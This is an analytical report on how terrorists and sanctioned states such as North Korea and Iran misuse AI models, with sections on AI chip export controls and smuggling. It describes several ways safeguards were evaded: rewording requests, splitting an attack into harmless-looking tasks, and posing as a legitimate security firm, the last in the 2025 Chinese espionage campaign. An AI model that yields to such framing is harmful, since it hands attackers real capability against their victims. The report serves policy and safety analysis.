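In a test published in July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism sent 27 AI models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases to measure how readily the models would help. It judged that 32 percent of the responses contained usable information. The figure is a share of responses, though DW's introduction says that about one-third of chatbots might help a terrorist.

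A response counted as "usable" if it helped meaningfully more than a web search. The organisation used software to run equivalent searches, then compared the model's response with what a competent person could have found in a similar time. On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, the response also had to be accurate. This is a better measure than counting refusals, because a model can answer a harmful request with nothing but public information or nonsense.

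The models fully refused in 57 percent of responses, and in another 15 percent they began with a refusal but then supplied the content. Assuming no full refusal counted as usable, roughly three-quarters of the other responses were usable. Rewording requests without changing their technical content raised the compliance rate from 17 to 42 percent, so some safeguards evidently depend on a request's wording.

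The models varied widely in safety. Claude, from Anthropic, and Falcon3, from the United Arab Emirates, ranked safest. Two models from the French company Mistral ranked at the bottom, along with two open-weight models that third parties had altered to remove their safeguards. One altered model complied with 89 percent of requests and the other with all of them.

The overall figure therefore depends on which models the organisation chose. Only four of the 27 were closed-weight, and two were altered. If each model received the same number of requests, leaving out the two altered models could lower the figure from 32 percent to about 27 percent. If terrorists mostly use altered models, the average greatly understates how much help they can get.

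Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor. It asked each question once, in English, without following up, and covered only 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse it had identified. A determined user would try again or switch to another model, so the results probably understate how often such a person would eventually get an answer.

Specialists graded the responses, but nobody checked whether an untrained person could follow them, obtain the materials or carry out an attack, so the results do not establish a minimum level of actual harm. Adam Hadley, the organisation's director, told DW that he was more worried about a chatbot coaching someone to make a bomb than about it replacing a manual. He may be right, but this version of the test did not assess coaching because it included no conversations.

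Fifteen of the 27 models went beyond public sources in at least one response about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. That category includes ordinary explosives, so the result is weak evidence of whether AI could help a terrorist cause an epidemic.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had tens of thousands of followers, hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, and scientists and engineers among its members. It sought biological weapons, but used sarin, a nerve agent, when it attacked the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. The attack killed 13 people in crowded, enclosed trains and stations, far fewer than the cult's wealth and expertise might suggest.

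The Islamic State had even greater resources. At its height it had about 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's. Between 2015 and 2017 it produced mustard gas, but only at relatively low concentrations, and its other chemical weapons were crude.

People draw different lessons from Aum. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the cult lacked knowledge AI can now supply, and that a similar group could do far worse with step-by-step guidance from a model on designing pathogens, finding materials and spreading the result. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) accepts that AI appears to be lowering the knowledge barrier, but argues that knowledge has rarely been the only limit, since material and organisational barriers remain. CSIS adds another barrier, tacit knowledge, which is the practical skill people learn by doing a task rather than reading about it.

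The disagreement is about how much of that practical skill a person can get from a chatbot. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They had 153 novices attempt biology laboratory tasks, some with AI models from mid-2025 and the rest with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet group. If the groups were about the same size, those percentages represent four and five people.

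With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect in either direction. The researchers also estimated that AI made success on a typical single task about 1.4 times as likely, but the interval around that estimate includes the possibility of no effect. If an improvement of that size applied independently to each of three tasks in a row, a person would be about 2.7 times as likely to complete all three. But the researchers found no sign of such a gain over the full sequence.

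The result is evidence against the claim that a mid-2025 chatbot could turn a beginner into a capable virologist. It is weaker evidence about people who already have laboratory training, as some Aum members did, and about newer models. No comparable trial with a 2026 model appears to have been published.

The main evidence on newer models comes from system cards, in which developers report their safety tests. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for helping with novel chemical or biological weapons.

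Anthropic's statement is somewhat credible because a company has little commercial reason to call its own product dangerous, although a warning can also advertise the model's capability and the need for its safeguards. The warning concerns a model without the safeguards meant to block such requests, so it does not show that terrorists have gained this capability. It is also consistent with the trial, because a model might do little for a novice who cannot keep cells alive but greatly help a trained team that is stuck on one difficult step.

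Other evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned publicly in June 2026 that some AI systems outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about highly technical laboratory procedures. Answering such questions is still easier than carrying out the procedures. In August 2026 Stanford scientists announced that they had used AI to design and make 16 new viruses, none of them a pathogen. This was real laboratory work, but specialists did it with specialist equipment.

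GNET (2026) criticises AI developers for focusing on catastrophic weapons and cyberattacks while neglecting the ways terrorists already use AI. The record from Nigeria supports that criticism. But a single successful biological attack could kill more people than many conventional ones, so developers have good reason to test for that risk even if very few groups would attempt such an attack.

Few groups have both the resources for such an attack and the desire to carry it out. A group that depends on local people for recruits and money has reason to avoid a disease that might kill them. The nihilists and apocalyptic cults that CSIS worries about most have no such supporters to lose, but they usually lack laboratories and trained staff. Aum had trained staff and wanted to commit mass killing, so it is much closer to the "well-resourced threat actors" in Anthropic's warning than to the lone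 individual Amodei described. Some former members of Boko Haram told Juelich that their group had also considered mass-casualty weapons, but the AI use they described was conventional.

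## What have North Korea, Iran and other sanctioned states done with AI?

North Korea and Iran have used AI mainly for work that their hackers, spies and propagandists were already doing. North Korea uses it to earn and steal money abroad. Iran uses it to watch its own citizens, spread propaganda and collect information on Israeli and American targets.

Much of the public evidence comes from AI companies' reports on accounts they have banned. Each report covers only that company's own service, and the company chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, presents its cases as the most notable and novel ones rather than typical misuse. Such reports can show that a country used AI in a particular way, but not how often.

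### How North Korea earns and steals money

North Korean programmers were taking remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities before chatbots became common, and their wages help fund the regime. Accomplices in the United States receive the employers' laptops, which the programmers then control from abroad, according to CSIS's *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion*. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), a report by 11 countries, puts 1,000 to 1,500 of these workers in China and smaller numbers in at least seven other countries. A UN resolution required member states to send them home by December 2019.

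North Korean workers now use AI at every stage of the scheme. They use it to write résumés for particular jobs, and in interviews some use it to change their voices or filter out background noise that might give them away. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) dates their wider use of deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) to the third quarter of 2025. Once hired, the workers use chatbots to write code and answer messages in English. The security company CrowdStrike knew of 320 cases in a year and thought the workers probably held three or four jobs at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *CrowdStrike report details scale of North Korea's use of AI*.

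Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described one of these schemes. North Korea used to have to train people for the work, which limited how many it could place. According to ITPro's *Anthropic admits hackers have weaponized its tools*, Anthropic said AI had removed this limit, because people who "cannot otherwise write basic code or communicate professionally in English" could now pass technical interviews and keep their jobs.

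If Anthropic is right, AI gave these workers substantial uplift. This is easier to observe than most of what terrorists have done with AI, because employers interviewed the workers and kept paying them. But Anthropic had to infer from their conversations with Claude how badly they would have done without it. Its estimate that such work is worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year is for the whole scheme, not for AI's contribution.

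North Korea makes even more money by stealing cryptocurrency. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's report attributes thefts of at least $1.19 billion to it in 2024 and $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025. In January 2026 the US State Department said that North Korea had stolen another $400 million since that report, bringing the 2025 total to more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

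These totals are poor evidence of whether AI has helped North Korea steal. A single theft of $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 accounts for about 85 percent of the nine-month figure, so one successful theft can double or triple a year's total. North Korean hackers also stole more than $600 million from Ronin, the payment network of an online game, in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. AI may contribute indirectly, though, because some of the false employees found jobs at cryptocurrency companies and stole hundreds of millions of dollars from them, according to CSIS.

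North Korean hackers also use AI for espionage. Lee (2025) reported in *North Korean hackers used ChatGPT to help forge deepfake ID* that a suspected state group had forged a South Korean military identity card to attack a target in South Korea. OpenAI could in principle detect this because the group was using ChatGPT.

*THE OFFLINE TURN*, a newsletter by cyberwarrior76, reports that in August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians found three programs for running language models on a server belonging to Kimsuky, a North Korean state hacking group. The operators had set up an AI system for searching a collection of documents, and in one query they asked for email passwords and the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets. They had also prepared audio transcription software and tools for building AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. No AI company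 could see or block any of this, which is worrying for anyone who relies on those companies to detect misuse.

North Korea is also developing AI for its armed forces. In March 2025 its state media reported that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of AI-equipped attack drones. The reports don't show how well the drones worked. Software that guides a drone needs far less compute than a frontier model. North Korea has no known frontier model and no factory that could make the chips to train one.

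### Surveillance, propaganda and military targeting in Iran

The Iranian cases in Anthropic's 2026 report include a great deal of spying on Iranians. Two linked units, which Anthropic associates with paramilitary and domestic security agencies, ran 16 Claude accounts. One unit claimed to have watched and profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. It used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts. The other built a browser extension that looked like a prayer-times tool but collected the identities of social media users.

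Three more accounts belonged to people working in or for state propaganda institutions. They used Claude to write campaign plans, manuals and material in six languages, and to make government messages look like the views of independent people. In a campaign about the 2026 war between Iran, the United States and Israel, they attributed false claims to Western research institutions, including RAND and Brookings.

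Anthropic thought that this work would have needed a fully staffed office without AI. It rated the operation's reach at three on a six-point scale, because the material appeared on several platforms and because channels aligned with Iran's Revolutionary Guards shared it. Across all the countries in the report, most of the influence material Anthropic found drew little or no genuine response. AI clearly saved the propagandists labour, but there is little sign that it changed anyone's mind.

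Another Iranian user used free accounts to build malware, along with fake login pages for stealing passwords. The user aimed the pages at people inside Iran and disguised some as tools for getting around censorship. Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less well when the user split the job into small pieces that each looked like ordinary web development.

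Iranian users also looked for targets abroad. One profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora, and separately used Claude to make malware harder to recognise. Another compiled handbooks for targeting US naval forces in the region, drawing on military photo captions, signals broadcast by ships and aircraft, and commercial satellite images. This user also had Claude list known flaws in shipboard equipment.

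All the naval information was public, and a state with trained analysts could have collected it by hand. But speed matters more in targeting ships than in propaganda, because a moving ship's position from last week is of little use to an attacker. Anthropic did not report that anyone used the handbooks in an attack.

These users worked with Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models and did not have its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. A policy that kept only the best models from Iran would therefore not have prevented what they did.

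### How did they get access?

North Korea and Iran have both relied heavily on ordinary commercial services. The South China Morning Post's *How North Korea’s unstoppable hackers are weaponising AI* (2025) names ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek among the models that North Korean hackers use. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so the Iranian propagandists registered with foreign phone numbers and connected through VPNs, which make a user appear to be somewhere else.

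Export controls on chips do not affect this route. US sanctions forbid most American business with both countries, but a company can't apply them to a customer whose real location it doesn't know.

Bans may not last long either. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a network that gave virologists access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. The operator was back within days, and within weeks he had changed his platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic did not name the countries, so the case is not evidence about Iran or North Korea. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official, said in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) that Russian, Chinese and North Korean researchers must not get such models. He wanted to limit the biological capabilities to trusted researchers, which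 would require companies to check who users are and where they work.

Kimsuky's server is an example of the second route, using open-weight models, which export controls on weights do not cover. Chip controls can still limit which of these models a group can run. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, so holding them in memory requires at least 18 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Smaller models run on a single good computer. A state that can steal a billion dollars could probably get 18 chips, but getting the thousands needed to train a frontier model would be much harder.

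The largest open-weight models are already useful to hackers. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that British and American government testers had the open-weight model Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, and it completed the attack once in ten attempts. The strongest closed-weight models, which the testers ran without some of their safeguards, succeeded six or seven times in ten.

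Rented computing and diverted chips matter most to a state that wants to train its own models. The clearest example of renting in Anthropic's report is Russian. A small team of freelancers rented a server with graphics chips to train models for a swarm of attack drones, with missions set in the fighting in Ukraine. One server is far too small to come under the US rule on remote access. There is little public evidence that Iran or North Korea has large numbers of diverted AI chips, and the best-known smuggling cases concern China.

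AI can also help people evade export controls. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find companies in mainland China and Hong Kong that could supply European goods, and to write enquiries that hid who would receive the goods. His briefings for his director described the plan as a way around European trade controls. The goods included magnetic sensors and oxygen systems for aircrew, not AI chips, but smuggling chips involves similar paperwork.

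### The Chinese espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known case of a state using AI to attack computers involves China, a rival power. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

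The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing their clients' defences. They had built software that split an attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless alone, and gave the tasks to several copies of the model. Claude mapped the targets' networks, found weak points, wrote code to exploit them, tried out stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours to find a flaw and break in, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings.

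Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. That figure measures how much work the operators handed over, not how well it went, and the company confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude's output included passwords that did not work and public information presented as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Woodward and Rogoyski report that independent analysts noted the tools were simple and mostly open source, and that what was new was how the group combined them and how many attacks it could run.

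The campaign is good evidence of what a commercial model could do for a well-resourced, professional team in 2025. Such a team can build the software that directs the model and recognise when the model has invented a result. The group also seems to have passed its access to other teams for longer operations. A small sanctioned state may have too few people for this. China also has its own AI companies to use if an American one bans its accounts.

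North Korea is a partial exception, because the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team judges that its cyber force is approaching China's and Russia's in sophistication. China's use of Claude is therefore better evidence about North Korean hacking than about hacking by most other sanctioned states. It isn't evidence that North Korea could train a frontier model, which requires chips and electricity as well as skill.

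Small teams may also be catching up with states. Anthropic's 2026 report describes one French-speaking hacktivist who used Claude, through stolen access keys, to break into at least 14 of 42 political parties, media outlets and other organisations in Europe. Anthropic concludes that states and smaller attackers now differ more in intent than in sophistication. Its evidence is too weak for that conclusion, because it chose cases for being notable and the hacktivist may already have been a good programmer. But the case shows that an attacker no longer needs a government's resources to run a large campaign.

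### Deterring states and stopping terrorists

A government that used AI to spread a disease or shut down a foreign power grid would risk retaliation against its territory and leaders once the victim worked out who was responsible. Retaliation is harder to threaten against terrorist groups, which often have no territory and may have some members who are willing to die, so governments have to rely more on keeping dangerous tools from them, catching the plotters and limiting the damage.

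Hendrycks and his co-authors do not expect threats to restrain small pariah states either, which seems too pessimistic about the worst attacks. North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and has never used one in war, presumably because its leaders want to survive. The threat that restrains them comes from American and South Korean armed forces and does not obviously depend on having the best AI models.

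Deterrence works much less well against theft and spying, because nobody expects a war over stolen cryptocurrency. Other kinds of pressure may work better. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team found that North Korea had laundered money through at least fifteen Chinese banks. Banks have a lot to lose from sanctions, but there is no similar target when a terrorist cell buys a chatbot subscription.

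AI could also weaken deterrence by making attackers harder to identify. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign that a state was behind it, but Anthropic says that inference is no longer reliable, so a government could disguise its own attack as the work of criminals.

Some armed groups resemble both a state and a terrorist organisation. Anthropic found a cell in northern Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, including one with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the cell had already built simulation software that works without Claude. The company did not say whom the cell worked for. The Houthis govern much of northern Yemen and have leaders whom others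 can threaten, but the United States lists them as a terrorist organisation. American and British air strikes in 2024 did not stop them from attacking ships.

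## Whom do export controls on AI chips stop?

American chip controls can stop a company from openly buying thousands of advanced chips, and they raise the cost of getting them in other ways. They do very little to stop a group that needs only about two dozen chips to run a model someone else has trained.

The controls are meant to stop developers who need thousands of chips, and the government mostly has Chinese developers in mind. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes the rule of 16 November 2026 as a step to limit China's use of American chips for training its best models. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the rule would help protect "America's lead in the AI race", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

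Officials have sometimes given broader reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) linked advanced chips to weapons of mass destruction as well as to surveillance, though in reference to China. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) connects the latest rule with growing concern about hacking and bioweapon design. But the passage it quotes from the rule is about companies from "countries of concern" training advanced models, and a terrorist who wants help with a weapon doesn't need to train a model.

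### How a licence requirement attaches to a chip

The Bureau gives a code to each entry on its list of goods, software and technology. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. Other entries, with codes ending in ".z", cover other products that contain such chips.

Whether a chip falls under the US export control category 3A090 depends mainly on its performance. Since October 2023, the main threshold has been a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, though some slower chips also qualify if they have a lot of processing power for their size. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the threshold.

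Listed chips need a licence only for some destinations. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) puts the number of these countries at about 40 before November 2026 and 45 since. Most of Europe is outside that group, so a German bank can buy H100s without a licence.

A sale anywhere in the world needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in Macau or in a Country Group D:5 country, the group under a US arms embargo. A sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Berlin therefore needs a licence, even if a German bank in the same city can order the same chips without one.

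American export controls also cover chips that never enter the United States. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology or equipment, and practically every advanced chip factory uses some. The November 2026 rule kept the worldwide version of this provision for AI chips, and the National Law Review notes that a chip remains covered after a foreign company builds it into a server.

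In the last step, the Bureau reviews the application under a presumption of denial, a presumption of approval, or, in a case-by-case review, neither. Direct sales to Iran or North Korea face a presumption of denial, which means the Bureau refuses unless the applicant gives it a strong reason not to. Most applications for the United Arab Emirates now have a presumption of approval, so the Bureau approves them unless it has a strong reason to refuse.

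These tests deal with products, countries and companies, so they suit a Chinese technology company much better than a terrorist cell, which has no registered headquarters. If the cell buys a server through a French front company, nothing in the steps above requires a licence. US sanctions forbid Americans to sell to a listed terrorist group in any quantity, but the ban stops a sale only if the seller recognises the customer.

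### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The first controls, in October 2022, applied to sales to China. The Bureau rejected calls for a longer delay before such rules took effect, arguing that six extra months would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. But the original threshold covered only chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100 with the same processing speed but slower connections, and sold it legally to Chinese customers.

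In October 2023 the Bureau closed this gap by dropping connection speed from the test. It also added the headquarters test and extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, through which chips might reach China. It presumed approval for most of those countries, so the purpose was to monitor shipments rather than stop them.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in its last days in January 2025, would have covered most of the world. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it divided countries into three groups. Companies could have sent chips to 18 allies and partners without a licence. Most other countries would have had an allocation, with a presumption of approval until their imports reached it and a policy of denial after that. Arms-embargoed countries would have faced a presumption of denial for any quantity. Even this rule had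 an exception for small orders, except those to embargoed countries.

It also contained the control on closed model weights mentioned earlier, the first of its kind in the United States. The control applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), but it exempted any closed-weight model less powerful than the best open-weight one, since there is little point in restricting a model when anyone can download a better one. The control would therefore have narrowed each time somebody published a better open-weight model.

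In May 2025, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The administration then relaxed the controls on China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the Nvidia H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and move less than 6,500 gigabytes a second to and from its memory. An independent American laboratory must test the shipments, and the seller may send China and Macau no more than half the number it has sold for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must check who uses the chips remotely, and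 the seller must list any remote users from certain countries, including Iran and North Korea.

The January 2026 rule is hard to reconcile with a policy aimed at rogue states. It left the presumption of denial in place for Iran, North Korea and every other embargoed country, and eased access only for China and Macau. The Bureau presented the change as a way to secure American leadership in AI.

In November 2026 the administration tightened the controls again with the limit on remote access described earlier. The Bureau said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. A supplier can't escape the limit by avoiding questions, because the Bureau presumes the supplier knows of a forbidden use if a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers.

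The limit applies across data centres that share work as one system, including to chips already in place. A data centre in Norway that starts renting enough H100s to a Chinese developer next year will need permission, even if it bought the chips for someone else. Computing used only to recommend products or posts is exempt, but a system that generates text or software is not, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

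The rule also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the government thinks chips sent there are more likely to end up elsewhere. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the seller files monthly reports.

The controls also burden countries that nobody accuses of smuggling. The rule tightened the conditions for factories to make advanced chips for outside designers, to prevent Chinese companies from ordering them indirectly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that designers based in Israel can't qualify as "authorized" and will face immediate disruption unless they already have a separate approval.

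### What 12 million TPP can do

The November limit of 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s, which is few for training a frontier model. An H100 performs perhaps 400 trillion useful operations a second during training. This is below its peak speed because developers often use numbers more precise than eight bits and the chips spend some time waiting for data. At 400 trillion operations a second each, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights.

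Smaller training runs would fit under the limit. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s to train its V3 model in 2024. 750 of those chips could supply that in about five months. So the rule can slow a company that wants to compete at the frontier, but a patient company can still train a good model without a licence.

Running a finished model takes far less than training one. Kimi K3 is a demanding test because it is among the largest open-weight models. Its weights take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits for each parameter, or adjustable number. Four bits is a fair assumption because storing the weights this way would not ruin the model. Nvidia's *Kimi K3* confirms that Moonshot trained the model in its later stages to work with four-bit weights.

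The computer also needs working memory for the text it is handling and for directing each piece of text to the right part of the model, which adds roughly 15 to 35 percent. At 25 percent, the total is 1.75 terabytes, which would fill 22 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Servers normally hold eight chips, so in practice the model needs three servers, with 24 chips and 1.92 terabytes in total. Very long documents might require a fourth server.

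Those 24 chips have a combined TPP of about 380,000, or 3 percent of the November limit. An H100 has no circuits for four-bit arithmetic, so software must convert the weights as it uses them, which slows the model somewhat. If the operator instead stored everything at eight bits, the model would need six servers, or 6 percent of the limit. Thunder Compute, a company that rents out AI chips, reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serving the model to customers. Sixty-four H100s would use 8 percent of the limit.

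TPP also measures the wrong thing for this purpose, because it counts arithmetic and the difficulty in running Kimi K3 is mostly memory. The model uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token (a word or part of one), according to Moonshot AI's documentation page *Kimi K3*, but all of them must be held in memory. Two servers of H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each, would be enough, and the total TPP would fall by a third.

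A company from an embargoed country could therefore rent enough H100s to run 31 copies of Kimi K3 without reaching the limit. It might still need a licence under an older control, which the Bureau says applies when such a company is the main remote user of a data centre's capacity. It would need a licence to buy even one H100, because the 750-chip allowance is only for renting. The November limit would not apply to a small group without a company in one of these countries.

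The group would still need money, someone able to run the servers and a provider that asked few questions. Three servers would also be too few for the huge number of simultaneous tasks a large cyber campaign might involve. But the export rules add little to these practical obstacles, and a smaller open-weight model would remove most of them.

### How many chips reach China illegally?

Smuggling is the main way around the rules for anyone who needs more chips than that, and all the large estimates of it concern China. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers sent China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s through 2025. The median estimate was 660,000, about a third of China's computing power.

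Researchers add up different chips by converting them to "H100-equivalents." ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they divide a chip's peak speed at eight-bit arithmetic by the H100's. China's total in these units is uncertain, partly because outsiders can't see how many chips Chinese companies hold.

Epoch AI has firmer evidence for a lower number, the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and investigative reporting described as diverted or missing. The rest of its median estimate of 660,000, more than half, comes from a model of the trade and allows for undetected smuggling. That allowance is reasonable, since smugglers try to avoid detection. Even the 300,000 includes accusations that no court has tested.

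Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated earlier that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, according to *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers gave their stock, the average was about 400 for listings of chips on cards and 1,200 for chips in servers. Together the listings implied around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warns that the data is patchy and likely unreliable, and sellers can easily exaggerate.

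China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the gap, but so might differences in how the two countries record goods that pass through a third country.

Gregory Allen told the House science committee in written testimony that he knew of no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, but that industry sources had told him it was under way by early 2024. Journalists at The Information interviewed people in eight smuggling networks that year. They later found that smugglers who expected an inspection had put the serial numbers of servers already in China on other machines, so that the labels would look correct to an inspector.

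Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that export controls depend on someone being able to check how buyers use chips after the sale and detect those that move through third countries, but provide no means of doing so. Chips that measure their own use might help, but Ansari cites an estimate that companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to get enough into use. Simpler location checks could come sooner. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports that a bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require companies to verify where their chips are.

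In November 2026 the Justice and Commerce Departments counted 17 defendants charged in six investigations during the current Trump administration, over alleged chip smuggling worth billions of dollars. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* also reports the arrest of a Californian accused of sending more than $300 million worth of chips to China. These are charges, not convictions, and the number of defendants is small for a trade as large as Epoch AI estimates.

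Stopping a large share of this trade would hurt Chinese developers. It would be a much smaller obstacle to a small group that needs only 24 chips, which is under 0.01 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate of the trade. An average listing of 400 cards, if genuine, could supply sixteen such groups.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power on Nvidia chips, is at the center of the best-known smuggling case, although nobody has yet established that it smuggled anything. AFP's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) reports that the case has exposed divisions within the Trump administration. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

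The dates are fairly well established. According to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report*, the US government began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that June. American and Singaporean officials then inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department is now running a criminal investigation. The two departments promised to act against "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", without alleging that any had.

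The main allegations come from journalists and other investigators. In October 2025, investigators claimed that Megaspeed had helped move about $2 billion worth of chips into China. The New York Times later reported that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months after Nvidia had put Megaspeed on the list. Nvidia replied that the Commerce Department had permitted shipments to Megaspeed.

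Megaspeed denies breaking any rules. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no diversion, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. Nvidia is not a neutral party, since Megaspeed had reportedly become its largest customer in Southeast Asia. Singapore's police opened a separate investigation in December 2025, which was still open in November 2026.

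Megaspeed openly served Chinese companies. Alibaba was reportedly its largest customer and had lent it money through subsidiaries. Moving a controlled chip into China without a licence was clearly illegal, but renting Alibaba the use of a chip in Malaysia was widely thought to be legal until the November rule. The Bureau now says that an existing control already covered some of these arrangements, though Morrison Foerster calls its claims about earlier data centres "contestable". If investigators find that all the chips stayed in Malaysia, the case will be better evidence of a gap in the rules than of smuggling.

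Yang (2026) reports in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* that Chinese universities on a US blacklist also obtained Nvidia chips.

### Have the controls slowed China?

The best argument for the controls is that training a frontier model takes a large number of good chips, and China has trouble making them. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, controls on chipmaking equipment make it expensive for China to manufacture AI chips in large numbers, and the software for Chinese chips is unstable and badly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years.

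The smuggling supports this argument, because buyers would not deal with criminals for chips they didn't need, and the risk presumably raises the price. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, the chips China made or bought legally equaled only about 1.2 million H100s by the end of 2025. The leaks were large, but they did not make up for the loss of open access to the market.

CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) predicted that the gap in AI capability between the United States and China would widen as the controls took hold. Supporters of the controls can also point out that developers need chips to test new ideas and to run models for millions of users, as well as for the final training. A company with few chips may produce an excellent model but be unable to serve it widely.

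DeepSeek is the usual counterexample. Its R1 model performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and came out a little over four months later. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese computing power, but argues that companies like DeepSeek have worked around the limit with more efficient methods. This is weaker evidence against the controls than it looks, because DeepSeek trained V3, the model underneath R1, on H800 chips. The 2022 rules set a badly drawn threshold that allowed those sales, so R1 shows what a company could do with chips the controls didn't block.

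The controls also give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers. In comments on the October 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. CNAS notes that China has put close to $100 billion into its chip industry through a state fund. Once Chinese chips are good enough, American companies lose the sales and the US government can no longer threaten to cut off the supply.

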